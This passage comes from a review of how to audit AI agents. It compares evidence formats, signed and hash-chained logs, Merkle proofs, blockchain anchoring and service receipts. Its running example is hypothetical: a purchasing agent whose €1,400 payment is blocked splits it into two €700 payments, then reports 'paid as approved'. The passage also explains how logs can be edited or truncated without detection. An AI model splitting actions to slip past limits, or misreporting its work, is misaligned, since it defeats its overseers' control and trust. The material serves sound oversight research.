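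The same problem affects every measure that divides by the number of relevant actions. An operator can calculate these measures in a test where the true sequence of actions is known, but an outside auditor generally can't do so from a log of live operations. With markers, the auditor could see that a phase had started and then stopped producing records, but not that an action had taken a route the harness doesn't observe, as the call that marked the invoice as paid did. The auditor would have to notice that the invoice's status had changed in the accounts system with no matching call in the trace.

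A blank field is ambiguous in the same way. An empty approval status could mean that nobody approved the payment or that the harness never searched for an approval. Recording "no approval found" with the time of the search removes that doubt and takes almost no extra work.

### Evidence from code, live calls and missing logs

Nian and colleagues support their position with three studies. One examines code before deployment, one intercepts tool calls during a run, and one tries to recover information after the logs are gone. They acknowledge that members of their group built the tools for all three, and that no study measures the five dimensions together on a single deployed system.

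*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that reads a project's Python code and configuration files without running the agent. It traces whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation such as executing a command, searches for exposed passwords, and flags excessive permissions. The team assembled its own test set of 22 samples with 42 known flaws. The scanner found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms, while two general-purpose scanners found 10 and 11 with no false alarms.

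Nian and colleagues report an archived scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, that produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on the auditability gap because they reason that projects with basic security problems are unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit.

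A project's security is weak evidence of the quality of its records, because a harness can keep a perfect record of an insecure tool's actions, and a secure project may keep no records. The connection is stronger when a flaw would let an agent run arbitrary code on the machine that stores its log.

It is also unclear how many of the 617 findings are real flaws. Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and got 680 raw findings. Automatic triage classed 615 of these (90.4%) as likely false positives. Of the other 65, 31 were confirmed and 34 needed manual review. The paper gives no comparable breakdown for the 617.

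Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, also checked the scanner's output, inspecting its findings on two other projects by hand. They confirmed no vulnerabilities in Langflow, where the scanner had mistaken dummy keys in test files for real credentials. In Aider, they confirmed three and found many false positives. Lv and colleagues were presenting a competing tool, and neither check covers the original six projects, so their error rates can't simply be carried over. Still, the 617 findings are better read as places to inspect than as defects, and they do not measure how many projects lack adequate logs.

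*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports that its gate added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive intercepted calls, with 99% of delays no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. The gate blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The developers chose those attacks, but even a random sample of 48 with no misses would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level.

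Aegis stores each call's tool name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision, with separate states for blocked, pending and approved calls. Its entries are signed and chained, so they reach Level 3. Attribution is weaker because the gate records which component made each call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

Other developers' measurements support the claim that protected records need not slow an agent much. All the checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* took about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call, on one laptop. *Governed MCP* (2026) measured 0.73 microseconds for the hash-chained audit step. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports that evaluating typical policies took less than a millisecond per call in the company's internal tests. These figures aren't directly comparable with Aegis's 8.3 milliseconds, which includes a network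 round trip, because they measure different parts of the work. They also leave out storage and the time people spend reviewing held calls, and *ATI*'s developers did not test their system under heavy load.

**Recovery from the final text.** The third study, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), examines what an auditor can learn from a text written by several agents and copied into a report without their names or logs. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window of 64 tokens, or word fragments, along the text and scores how well each key fits. A change in how clearly the best-fitting key stands out suggests that another agent has taken over.

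The researchers tested teams of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples per setting. The method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent, a modest gain over the 74% to 84% achieved with two existing text-marking methods adapted to the task. On scales where 1 is perfect, the overlap between recovered and true segments was 0.814 to 0.843, and the similarity between recovered and true handover patterns was 0.912 to 0.949. Those patterns describe the order of segments in the text and may not match how the agents communicated while working.

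A harder test used failed runs in which the agent at fault was already known. The researchers removed the agents' names from the transcripts and had a language model identify the agent at fault by three different procedures. The model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the recovered identities and in 0% to 4.2% without them, a baseline that was bound to be low because those transcripts named nobody. With the names intact, the same procedures were right in 33% to 54% of cases on the keyed transcripts. An auditor who relied on the recovered identities would therefore miss the agent at fault more than three times in four.

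The method also needs the agents' cooperation when they write, and Nian, Cao and colleagues exclude deliberate removal or forgery of the signal from its scope. Ordinary editing also weakens the signal. Replacing 10% of the segments with unmarked text reduced token accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. In the purchasing run, the surviving phrase "paid as approved" is far shorter than the window, and even a correct attribution would show only which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues rightly do not credit the method with support for checking policies or protecting evidence.

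### Are the five dimensions necessary and sufficient?

Nian and colleagues argue that removing any of the five dimensions leaves the verdict incomplete or untrustworthy, and that any proposed sixth either reduces to one of the five or is a constraint on how people design audits. They do not formally prove that the five are complete, and they acknowledge that agents with physical effects or real-time safety limits may require more.

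The five dimensions are necessary for a full verdict based on the operator's record alone, which is a narrower claim than the paper makes. A finance director who asks only whether any invoice exceeded the limit doesn't need the chain of responsibility. Independent evidence can also compensate for weak integrity. If the bank directly confirms two debits of €700, the auditor doesn't have to rely on an editable log alone to establish them.

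Sufficiency is harder to defend, because a record could pass every threshold and still mislead an auditor about the outcome. For instance, the bank might later reject a payment that the tool had accepted. Nian and colleagues could reply that fidelity requires the fields needed to reconstruct an action's effect, including the bank's confirmation. This works only if engineers know to ask for a verified outcome, because the fidelity measure counts the fields present and does not test whether their contents are true.

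None of the seven thresholds measures access to the evidence either, although Nian and colleagues include exposing the evidence in their definition of auditability. An operator could meet all seven and still refuse to let an auditor see the log.

The paper treats timeliness as part of policy checkability and measures it by detection latency. This latency ends when the record first makes a violation determinable, even if nobody looks at the record. With the full log, the entry for the second €700 payment makes the breach of the invoice rule determinable almost at once, so the latency is close to zero even if the auditor arrives a year later. Latency is also undefined when nobody detects a violation, so a monitor that misses every violation does not get a bad score. Anyone deciding whether an agent may continue needs to know how long the finding took to reach them, and none of the ten measures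 captures that.

Nian and colleagues argue that privacy limits how people collect, keep and redact evidence but is not part of auditability. They list redaction, encryption, selective recording and hashed summaries as possible remedies, but acknowledge that they have not shown which would preserve enough detail for an audit. This is difficult because, by their own proposition, redacting a required field makes the policy undecidable. A hashed supplier name might still let an auditor check it against a hashed list of approved suppliers, but an ordinary hash of the amount would not show whether it exceeded €1,000. The harness could store "below the limit" instead of the amount, which would be enough to check the single-payment rule. But the company would then be unable to apply the invoice rule when it later realised it needed one.

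The framework also covers only structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. Nian and colleagues give an example of a rule it doesn't cover, a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. Whether a message breaks that rule may depend on what the recipient already knows. The decidability rate leaves such rules out, so a company could report 100% even if its most serious obligations weren't counted. A human auditor can still judge them, but will usually need the full message and the surrounding correspondence, which are the parts of a record most likely to contain personal data.

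## Which evidence formats have been proposed?

Once engineers know which fields their policies require, they need a format for storing them that lets an auditor's software read the operator's records. The published proposals differ most in what each record covers, which may be a single call, a decision, a session or a finished piece of work. This matters for the purchasing run because its violation consists of two payments that look harmless separately, and it is harder to find if the payments are stored in unconnected records.

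### Single calls and single decisions

OpenTelemetry uses the smallest unit, the span, which describes one operation such as a call to a language model. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of basic facts about these operations. A shared trace identifier lets engineers reassemble a run from spans emitted by different programs. But the conventions require only two fields for a model call, which are not enough to check any of the purchasing company's constraints. An operator could comply fully without recording a policy version, an approval status or a signature.

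Two of the proposals use OpenTelemetry as a carrier and add their own governance fields. The names of these fields begin with "soos" in Sato's *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) and with "agt" in Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*. A program that finds refused actions in one format would therefore need a translation table to find them in the other. Sato also treats the telemetry system as untrusted, so the software that enforces the rules adds a hash to each span before releasing it. An auditor can then verify the final record without access to the telemetry store.

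Microsoft's specification, still marked 1.0-DRAFT, is part of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks agents' actions against policies. Each entry records one decision. A basic entry must include the time, the type of event, the agent, the action and the decision, which can be allow, deny, escalate or warn. An amount would go into an optional metadata field, so the purchasing company could produce a valid entry for each of its three payment calls without recording €1,400 or €700.

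A fuller version of the entry adds optional fields for the approver, the rule that matched, the policy version and the outcome. The outcome defaults to "success", so a reader cannot tell a confirmed success from a field that nobody filled in. Hashes link the entries, but the schema has no field for a signature. The hash covers nine fields but omits the policy version. Microsoft warns about this omission and plans to fix it in version 1.1. The hash also omits the policy decision, which Microsoft doesn't mention in the warning. Someone could change "deny" to "allow" without breaking the chain, unless the decision also appears in a field that the hash covers.

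For a closer look at one decision, the toolkit can assemble a decision bill of materials, a list of the inputs, context and results. It does this afterwards, in four steps:

1. Search the audit log for events within five seconds of the decision.
2. Add the trust score that the agent had at the time.
3. Add the policies in force and the results of evaluating them.
4. Add the telemetry spans from the same trace.

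Each item records its source, a confidence score and whether the software observed or inferred it, a distinction much like the one Wang and colleagues draw. A completeness score is the share of five required items that the search found: the agent's identity, its trust score, the rules evaluated, the type of action and the decision. A bill for the second €700 payment could therefore score 1.0 without the amount, the invoice number or the approval status. The search could also miss the blocked €1,400 call, because a model often takes more than five seconds to respond. The last two steps might recover the call if the calls share a trace.

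The toolkit tracks files separately, in a chain of deltas. Each delta lists the files that changed in one turn of a session, with a hash of the new content and the hash of the previous delta. A commitment record then stores the final hash, the participants and the number of deltas. That number could expose deletions from the end of a chain, which the checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure* missed. For now, the toolkit keeps commitment records only locally. The deltas cover only files, so they would not include the payments.

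Microsoft also requires that recording never delay a decision. The queue that exports governance events holds 1,024 events by default and discards the oldest when it is full. The software counts the discarded events, so an auditor who relies on the exported stream could learn how many are missing but not what they were.

Tallam's five-plane architecture also keeps one record per decision, but links it to the enforcement that followed. A reasoning plane makes each decision once, taking into account the chain of delegation and the session history. Four other planes, covering the network, identities, devices and data, carry it out. Besides allowing or denying an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, escalate it, defer it, roll it back, narrow the agent's permissions or modify the inputs. Tallam reports that a reference implementation of the decision engine produced reconstructible evidence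 in every trial, but leaves a test of the full system with live agents to future work.

### A signed record for each session

Sato's proposal centres on the Session Audit Record. A governing component, which does the job of the purchasing company's harness, enforces policy and keeps an append-only log. When a session ends for any reason, this component must generate and digitally sign a summary before confirming to anyone that the session has closed. If it can't obtain a signature for the session's log, the session stays open until it can, whereas Microsoft chose to drop events and continue.

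The record identifies the session, the agent's mandate, the start and end times and the reason for closing. It also lists the goals the agent declared, the decision on each, and any escalations, state changes and violations, while the full details stay in the log. A running number helps an auditor notice missing sessions, and an optional field points to an earlier session that caused this one.

Sato sets stricter requirements for policy versions than Microsoft does. The session record must contain a hash of the whole set of policies in force, and each policy evaluation must name the policy, its version and the legal provision behind it.

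The field for the session's overall decision works less well. "ALLOW" means that the component authorised every governed action, and "DENY" means that a refusal ended the session. Neither value describes the purchasing run, in which the harness refused one call but the session continued and ended normally, so an auditor would have to read the individual decisions.

To check outcomes, the component compares each change of state with what the agent declared it would do. A mismatch is a critical finding, and the session cannot continue until a person resolves it. The check covers only the state that the component tracks, so it doesn't confirm a payment with the bank. The record must also exist before the session closes, so it could not include a debit that appears the next day.

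The draft defines five types of audit:

1. In the self-audit, the component checks its own log after every entry for inconsistencies, such as a change of state that the agent never declared.
2. The session-close audit produces the Session Audit Record.
3. An event-triggered alert notifies the registered auditors while the session is still running.
4. In a scheduled audit, internal auditors look for patterns across sessions.
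5. In an external audit, a regulator or accounting firm inspects records for a limited time.

Alert severity ranges from low to critical. An automatic approval produces a high-severity alert, and three or more escalations in one session produce a medium-severity one. An ordinary refusal is not one of the draft's sixteen registered triggers, so the blocked €1,400 call would appear in the session record but might not alert anyone.

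Sato also separates the roles of managers and auditors. A manager who decides escalations is not an auditor and receives no alerts. An internal auditor can read the records but may not decide escalations, which stops people from suppressing findings about their own decisions. The operator grants temporary access to a verified external auditor. The draft's remaining category, the self-auditor, is the software function that performs the self-audit.

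The external auditor produces an Audit Package, which contains every session record, log entry, alert and violation within an agreed scope, along with the written reasons for policies and human decisions. The governing component signs a hash of the contents. Because the operator sets the scope, a package can contain everything in scope and still omit a relevant session.

The draft uses SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) to give outsiders a copy of the session records that the operator cannot secretly alter. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, is developing this architecture. An identified party signs a statement and submits it to an append-only log, which returns a receipt proving that the statement is included. Sato treats each session record as such a statement and adds the links between sessions. Sato requires submission only at the highest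 of three conformance levels, where the governing component runs in hardware that can attest to its own state, and recommends it at the other two.

### What standing does an Internet-Draft have?

The Governance Audit Record is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF. It lapses after at most six months, and under its standard notice, other documents should cite it only as "work in progress". Its "Standards Track" label reflects Sato's aim and does not mean that the IETF has adopted the draft. Its status is much weaker than that of a standard from a formal standards body, such as ISO/IEC 24970 or the European draft prEN 18229-1. Sato declares that the format satisfies part of the AI Act's article on logging, but an individual draft has no authority to settle that.

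Sato's draft is also changing quickly. On its page for version 04, the IETF already recommends citing version 06, dated 26 August 2026. Version 06 still has inconsistencies. In one section, the code ALE-002 means that someone has suspended an agent's authority, and in another it means that a session has halted cleanly. To implement the format, an engineer must also know nine companion drafts by Sato.

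### One statement for each piece of work

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format that attaches evidence to the finished product. Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, which sells registries for storing software. Their main example is a commit, a saved change to a program's code. Several agent sessions may contribute to one commit, but the commit doesn't identify them, so the format adds a signed statement that links the commit to the logs of those sessions.

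Each session log should contain the prompts, the agent's written reasoning, its replies, and its tool calls with their results. However, the only mandatory fields are a session identifier, the name and version of the harness, and a timeline with at least one event, so a log can omit even the model's name.

The software around the agent signs the statement when someone makes the commit. The statement must give the commit's address and digest (a hash that identifies its exact content), the harness used, an accountable owner, the result, and the start and end times. For code development, it must also cite at least one session log by digest. Listing policies, guidelines and human reviewers is optional. In the worked example, the same person is both owner and reviewer, so a completed reviewer field does not prove that the review was independent.

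Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature shows who produced the statement, but not that its claims are true or that it includes every relevant fact. They want the company's delivery platform to check the statement before accepting or releasing code, and to refuse any commit whose evidence is missing.

A similar statement for each invoice would help the purchasing company. If two agents each paid €700 in separate runs, a statement that cited both runs would link the two payments. The outcome would be harder to identify, though, because a paid invoice, unlike a commit, has no digest calculated from its content. The company would have to choose a document to represent it, such as the bank's confirmation.

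### Records from the other parties

The formats proposed so far rely mainly on software that the operator runs. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user, the agent and the outside service each record their own part. Identifiers passed along with every request link these records. In the invoice example, the company's approval system would record any approval, the agent's side the payment calls, and the bank the debits.

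This design is the best suited to verified outcomes because the affected system supplies its own record. Kühlewind and Birkholz also argue that an agent's records of itself are not enough to give a third party proof that nobody can later deny. They therefore treat the record store as logically separate from the agent. They also allow each agent's operator to run its own store, and accept that this places more trust in the operator. The proposal's weakness is its dependence on outside services. If the bank doesn't store the identifier sent with the payment, someone still has to match the debits to the run by hand.

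### The purchasing run as one record

The record below combines the most useful fields from these proposals, none of which produces exactly this record. The run number and policy hash follow Sato, the software versions follow Kainan and Hershman, and the bank's entry follows Kühlewind and Birkholz. The record omits the routine steps of reading the invoice and marking it as paid.

| Field | Value | Audit question it answers |
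|---|---|---|
| Run | No. 412, following no. 411 | Is a run missing? |
| Software | Versions of the harness, agent and model | Which system acted? |
| Authority | Named employee, then the service that started the run, then the agent | Who was responsible? |
| Policy | Payment limit, version 3, with a hash of its text | Which rule applied at the time? |
| Action at 09:14:05 | Pay €1,400 on invoice 2210 to the supplier's account; no approval found; blocked | What did the agent attempt? |
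| Action at 09:14:19 | Pay €700 on the same invoice to the same account; no approval found; allowed; tool returned "accepted" | What did the harness let through? |
| Action at 09:14:31 | Pay another €700, with the same details and result | Did the payments exceed the limit together? |
| Self-report | "Paid as approved" | What did the agent claim? |
| Signature | The harness's key, covering every field above | Who vouches for the record, and has anyone changed it? |
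| Added the next day | Bank's ledger: two debits of €700, none of €1,400 | Did the money move? |
| Added after the review | Policy version 4, with a limit per invoice: the second €700 payment is a violation | Did the agent comply under the corrected rule? |

The last two rows need their own signatures because they come from later checks. If the company added them to the original record, the first signature would no longer match.

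### Comparison and evidence of use

| Format | Unit of record | Main contents | Protection and link to policy | Treatment of outcomes | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | One operation | Operation and provider | Neither required | Tool results only if the operator opts in | Draft conventions with working software |
| Microsoft's specification | One decision | Time, event type, agent, action, decision | Hash chain; policy version optional and outside the hash | Optional; defaults to "success" | Draft with reference code in preview |
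| Tallam's evidence record | One decision | The decision and its enforcement | Tamper-evident; tied to one policy decision | What each enforcement plane did | Reference code for the decision engine |
| Sato's Governance Audit Record | One session | Mandate, times, decisions, changes of state, violations | Signed by the governing component; policy hash required | Compares changes of state with the agent's declarations | Individual draft; outside checks of an earlier version |
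| Kainan and Hershman's statement | One piece of work | Result, owner, software, times, session logs | Signed by the software around the agent; policies optional | Digest of the finished commit | Specification only |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture | One party's part in an interaction | Illustrative examples | Attestation and public logging both optional | The outside service's own record | Individual draft; architecture only |

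There is little evidence that these formats work between organisations. Sato reports that independent checks at an IETF hackathon found three ambiguities in the rules for hashing a session's log. Version 04 clarified those rules, but version 05 replaced the method because two different sets of records could in principle have produced the same hash, so the hackathon result does not apply to the current version. The reported findings also concern how programs calculate hashes, not whether an auditor could reach a correct verdict. Kainan and Hershman say that they describe their components but do not report them in operation. Microsoft's reference code shows that engineers can implement its format, but not that any auditor has relied on it.

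Retention periods also differ. Sato recommends keeping session records for at least 12 months, while Microsoft's toolkit deletes entries after 90 days unless the operator changes the setting. Under that default, an auditor who arrived a year after the purchasing run would find no entries from it.

### One schema or several?

The strongest case for a common schema comes from actions that cross organisational boundaries, where a company, its agent's supplier and its bank may each keep good records that nobody can connect. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a session to form a working group on this problem. The request lists a data model for the records as still to be created. In July, Mih (2026), in *Agent Accountability Conformance*, a draft on how to verify such records, still invited discussion on "whatever venue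 is chartered", which suggests that the work had no agreed forum yet.

A general schema can also carry assumptions from the sector it came from. Sato's format allows three sources for an escalation, one of which, "TRAVELER_REQUEST", has no meaning for a purchasing agent. The format also requires a link to a legal provision, but the €1,000 limit is the company's own rule and may not come from any statute. A format made for one sector can define more precise fields. Software developers can identify an outcome by its digest, while a payments format would need the number of debits, their total and the account that received them.

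Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, instead propose separate profiles for whether the agent had permission, which person authorised the action, and what the agent did. A shared digest of the action joins the profiles. Sato warns that this join can fail without alerting either party. If one system writes the amount as the text "700" and another writes "700.00", the digests differ, but each record still passes its own checks.

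A small common core with sector-specific additions seems the most workable arrangement. The core would hold the identifiers, times, chain of authority, policy version, decision and signature, which an auditor needs in almost any field. Each sector would define the inputs its rules depend on and what counts as a verified outcome. A core alone would not be enough, because Nian and colleagues' proposition about missing fields applies to any schema, however widely adopted.

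## How can an outsider tell that a record is genuine and complete?

A shared format would let an auditor's software read the purchasing company's records, but the company could have changed them before handing them over. An outsider therefore needs to check that a record is genuine, meaning nobody has altered its entries since the harness wrote them, and complete, meaning every relevant action has an entry. Cryptography is good at detecting altered entries but much weaker at detecting missing ones.

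The simplest protection is append-only storage, which guards against accidental changes and tampering by most employees. However, whoever administers the storage can usually lift the restriction or copy an edited version of the log to a new disk, so an outsider still has to trust the administrator.

### What a hash chain catches

A hash function H turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the data gives a different value, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value. In a hash chain, the harness calculates a value for each entry from the entry itself and the previous value:

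hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each value therefore depends on every entry so far.

A toy hash function shows the mechanism with numbers small enough to check by hand. Each entry is only an amount, and the chain starts at 0. To get each entry's value, the function multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the amount, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,009. The blocked call for €1,400 gets 391, the first €700 payment gets 410, and the second gets 543. An employee who wants to hide what happened could tamper with this log in three ways.

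| What the employee does | If the stored values stay as they were | If the employee recalculates them |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the blocked €1,400 to €900 | The entry gives 900, not the stored 391 | 900, 946, 259: the chain looks valid |
| Deletes the blocked call | The next entry gives 700, not the stored 410 | 700, 555: the chain looks valid |
| Deletes the last payment | 391, 410: the chain looks valid | Nothing needs recalculating |

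A hash chain on its own catches only careless tampering. The hash function is public, so anyone who can write to the log can change an entry and recalculate the hashes. They can also delete the most recent entries without recalculating anything. Nian and colleagues' integrity scale puts a hash chain at Level 2, which is generous if the person under suspicion can rewrite the whole file.

The chain is much more useful when someone else keeps a copy of the last value, 543, where the employee can't change it. The three altered logs end in 259, 555 and 410, so comparing a log's last value with that copy is enough to detect any of them.

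### Signatures and stolen keys

The harness can also sign each value with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee without the private key can recalculate the chain but can't sign the new values. The test of *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* showed that signatures don't reveal whether the end of the chain has been cut off. They also don't protect against anyone who has the private key, and an attacker who takes over the harness's machine will probably find it there.

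Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap way to limit the damage. An attacker who captures the machine cannot read the entries written before the break-in, and cannot change or destroy them undetected. The protection of earlier entries against later changes is called forward integrity, a property that the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined in 1997. A common way to achieve it is to keep replacing the key:

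1. The auditor creates a first key, K₁, and gives a copy to the harness.
2. For each entry i, the harness uses the key Kᵢ to calculate an authentication code, a short value that nobody can produce without that key.
3. The harness then calculates the next key, Kᵢ₊₁ = F(Kᵢ), and erases Kᵢ. Nobody can feasibly run the function F backwards.
4. The auditor, who still has K₁, can later recalculate every key and check every code.

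In the purchasing run, the harness logged four entries: reading the invoice, the blocked call and the two payments. An attacker who breaks in after the fourth finds only K₅ and cannot derive K₂ from it, which they would need to forge a code for the blocked call. However, the attacker can write false entries from the fifth onwards. They can also delete the two payments and pretend that logging stopped before them, which the auditor will notice only by knowing how many entries there should be.

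Replacing the key protects the log better against a thief than against the operator. If the operator created K₁ and kept a copy, it could rewrite the whole log. The auditor could also forge entries, because the same keys create and check the codes. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) addresses this second problem with public-key cryptography, so that the key used to verify entries can't create them.

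### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check the record of one payment without seeing all the company's other payments. The harness hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, remains.

The four entries in the purchasing run have hashes a, b, c and d, so the root is H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)). To prove that the second €700 payment is in the tree, the company supplies that entry along with c and H(a ‖ b). The auditor calculates d from the entry, then H(c ‖ d), then the root, and compares the result with a root obtained earlier. This is called an inclusion proof. It needs about log₂(n) hashes for n entries, which is two for four entries and 20 for a million. At 32 bytes per hash, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

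An inclusion proof can show that an entry is present, but not that there are no others like it. The company could give the auditor a valid proof for the first €700 payment without disclosing the second.

### Anchoring and the Agent Flight Recorder

Both the chain and the tree depend on someone else holding the final value. Anchoring means placing that value where the operator can't change it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined all these layers in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. It records eight things about each tool call:

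- the action that the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources that the agent had read
- the versions of the software
- the chain of delegated authority

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and providers may forbid customers from logging it.

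The recorder chains the events and groups them into epochs of, for example, 100 events each. It builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ for epoch t and links it to the previous epoch by calculating Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁). It then publishes only Rₜ and a pointer to the previous root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. The events stay with the operator, who can encrypt them and release the keys to, say, three events out of a thousand. This selective disclosure works only while the operator cooperates, because anyone who obtains an epoch's key, for example through a subpoena, can read the whole epoch.

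The threat model is an attacker who takes over the agent's machine at some point and then edits, deletes or reorders log entries, or forks the log to show different people different histories. The design requires at least one of three assumptions to hold: the anchored roots stay available and unchanged, the verifier's keys and any outside monitoring stay secure, or a copy of the raw log exists on another machine. Detecting that the attacker deleted the latest entries after the break-in requires the copy of the raw log.

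Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often the verifier detected the tampering. It detected none with plain logging, and no version raised a false alarm.

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 90% | 100% | 100% |
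| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect changes to the final event because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle results depend on the attacker not changing the stored tree. Someone with full control of the machine could recalculate the tree, just as the employee recalculated the toy chain, and nothing on that machine would reveal the change. Anchoring is therefore more important for detecting edits and deletions than the table suggests.

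**Overhead.** The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. That is an increase of about 27 microseconds, although the paper describes the whole 48 as added delay. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The event that closes each epoch took up to about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction, though a live system could do this in the background. A replay of 38 events from five real runs by a coding agent showed a similar pattern.

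The cost of anchoring depends on how many events go into each epoch. Smaller epochs require more transactions but leave less of the log exposed, because an attacker can rewrite whatever the recorder has not yet anchored. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and projected the fees for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for a cheaper layer-2 network built on top of it.

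| Events per epoch | Exposed period at one event per second | Cost of anchoring 100,000 events on Ethereum | Cost on the layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Many agents produce far fewer than one event per second. If the purchasing agent produced 20 events a day, an epoch of 100 would take five days to fill, and during that time someone could rewrite the record of the split payment. A company with a slow agent should anchor at fixed time intervals instead. At the paper's assumed prices, anchoring once an hour on the layer-2 network would cost less than six cents a day.

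Many companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a timestamping service or a public log may be simpler and cheaper if the parties have already agreed on an auditor. For example, the purchasing company's harness could send its auditor the latest root every evening. The case for a blockchain is strongest when two organisations end up in a dispute without having chosen a neutral party.

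Even then, a verifier has to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and the operator announces this separately. A dishonest operator could run two recorders under two accounts and later announce whichever has the better-looking history. An anchor also proves only that a set of records existed by a certain time. If the operator loses or withholds the records, nobody can reconstruct them from a 32-byte root.

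### Receipts from the services an agent uses

All of these methods protect a record that the operator's own software wrote. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services the agent calls write the record instead. Each service issues a receipt, which is a signed statement that the call took place. (SCITT uses "receipt" to mean a log's proof that it includes a statement.) Figuera's protocol, Sello, assumes an attacker who controls both the agent and its operator.

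Suppose the purchasing company rents its agent from a hosting firm. The company is then what Figuera calls the agent's owner, and the hosting firm is the operator, with control over the harness and its log. A payment would go as follows:

1. The company gives the agent an access token that contains the company's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the hosting firm can't swap in another key.
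2. The agent presents the token to the bank with its payment request. The bank checks the signature and makes or refuses the payment.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of the response, the result and the time.
4. The bank encrypts the receipt with the company's key, signs it with its own key and publishes it to a transparency log. This is a public, append-only Merkle tree, and independent witnesses sign its root so that whoever runs the log can't quietly rewrite it.
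5. The company calculates a hash of the token and searches the log for receipts labelled with it. For each one, it checks the inclusion proof and the bank's signature, then decrypts the contents.

The company would find two receipts for the purchasing run, and the hosting firm could not forge or alter them. The blocked €1,400 call never reached the bank, so evidence of it would have to come from the harness's log. A receipt contains a hash of the request rather than the request itself, so the company would need its own copy of the request to confirm the amount, unless the bank added the amount in an optional field.

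One of Sello's rules could hide a split payment. To stop a service from issuing the same receipt twice, the owner treats receipts as one event if they match in service, token, type of action, request, response and time to the nearest second. The two €700 payments were 12 seconds apart, so they would count separately. If a faster agent had sent both within the same second and the bank had given identical replies, the company would have counted them as one payment. A unique transaction number in each reply would prevent this.

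Figuera measured only the cryptographic work, on a laptop with a simulated log. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, and verifying one took 0.28 milliseconds. Each receipt was 467 bytes, and checking 100,000 of them would take about 32 seconds of computing time. The tests did not include sending receipts to a real log over a network, and the security analysis is an informal argument.

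Figuera also compared Sello with seven similar projects and concluded that the service doesn't sign the receipt in any of them. This seems unfair to Signet, one of the seven, because the paper itself describes a version of Signet in which the server signs responses with its own key.

**Dependence on the services.** Figuera acknowledges that no service issues Sello receipts in 2026 and that none currently has a reason to. He suggests this could change if a law required receipts, if payment systems required them for settlement, or if customers paid more for services that issued them. A bank already keeps a ledger, so its receipts would mainly add the token's hash, which ties each debit to the agent without manual matching. Receipts would add more at a small software service that keeps poor records, but it probably has even less reason to issue them.

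The scheme also can't detect an agent that avoids participating services, or a service that colludes with the operator to issue false receipts. The log can also omit receipts without being detected. If twenty receipts match a query and the log returns only ten, each of the ten will pass every check. Figuera lists three remedies: have the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, download the whole log and search it locally, or have services publish to several independent logs. The first version of Sello specifies none of them.

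Only the owner can decrypt the receipts. An auditor who has the token could count them and see which services signed them, but would need the company's help to read them. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt to a regulator as well, but has not built this.

### What a genuine record can still get wrong

None of these protections shows that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. Suppose the harness searched an outdated approvals database and recorded "no approval found" for an invoice that a manager had approved. The chain, the signature and the anchor would all preserve the mistake. An anchor at 10:00 proves the entry existed by then, but not that the harness wrote it at 09:14.

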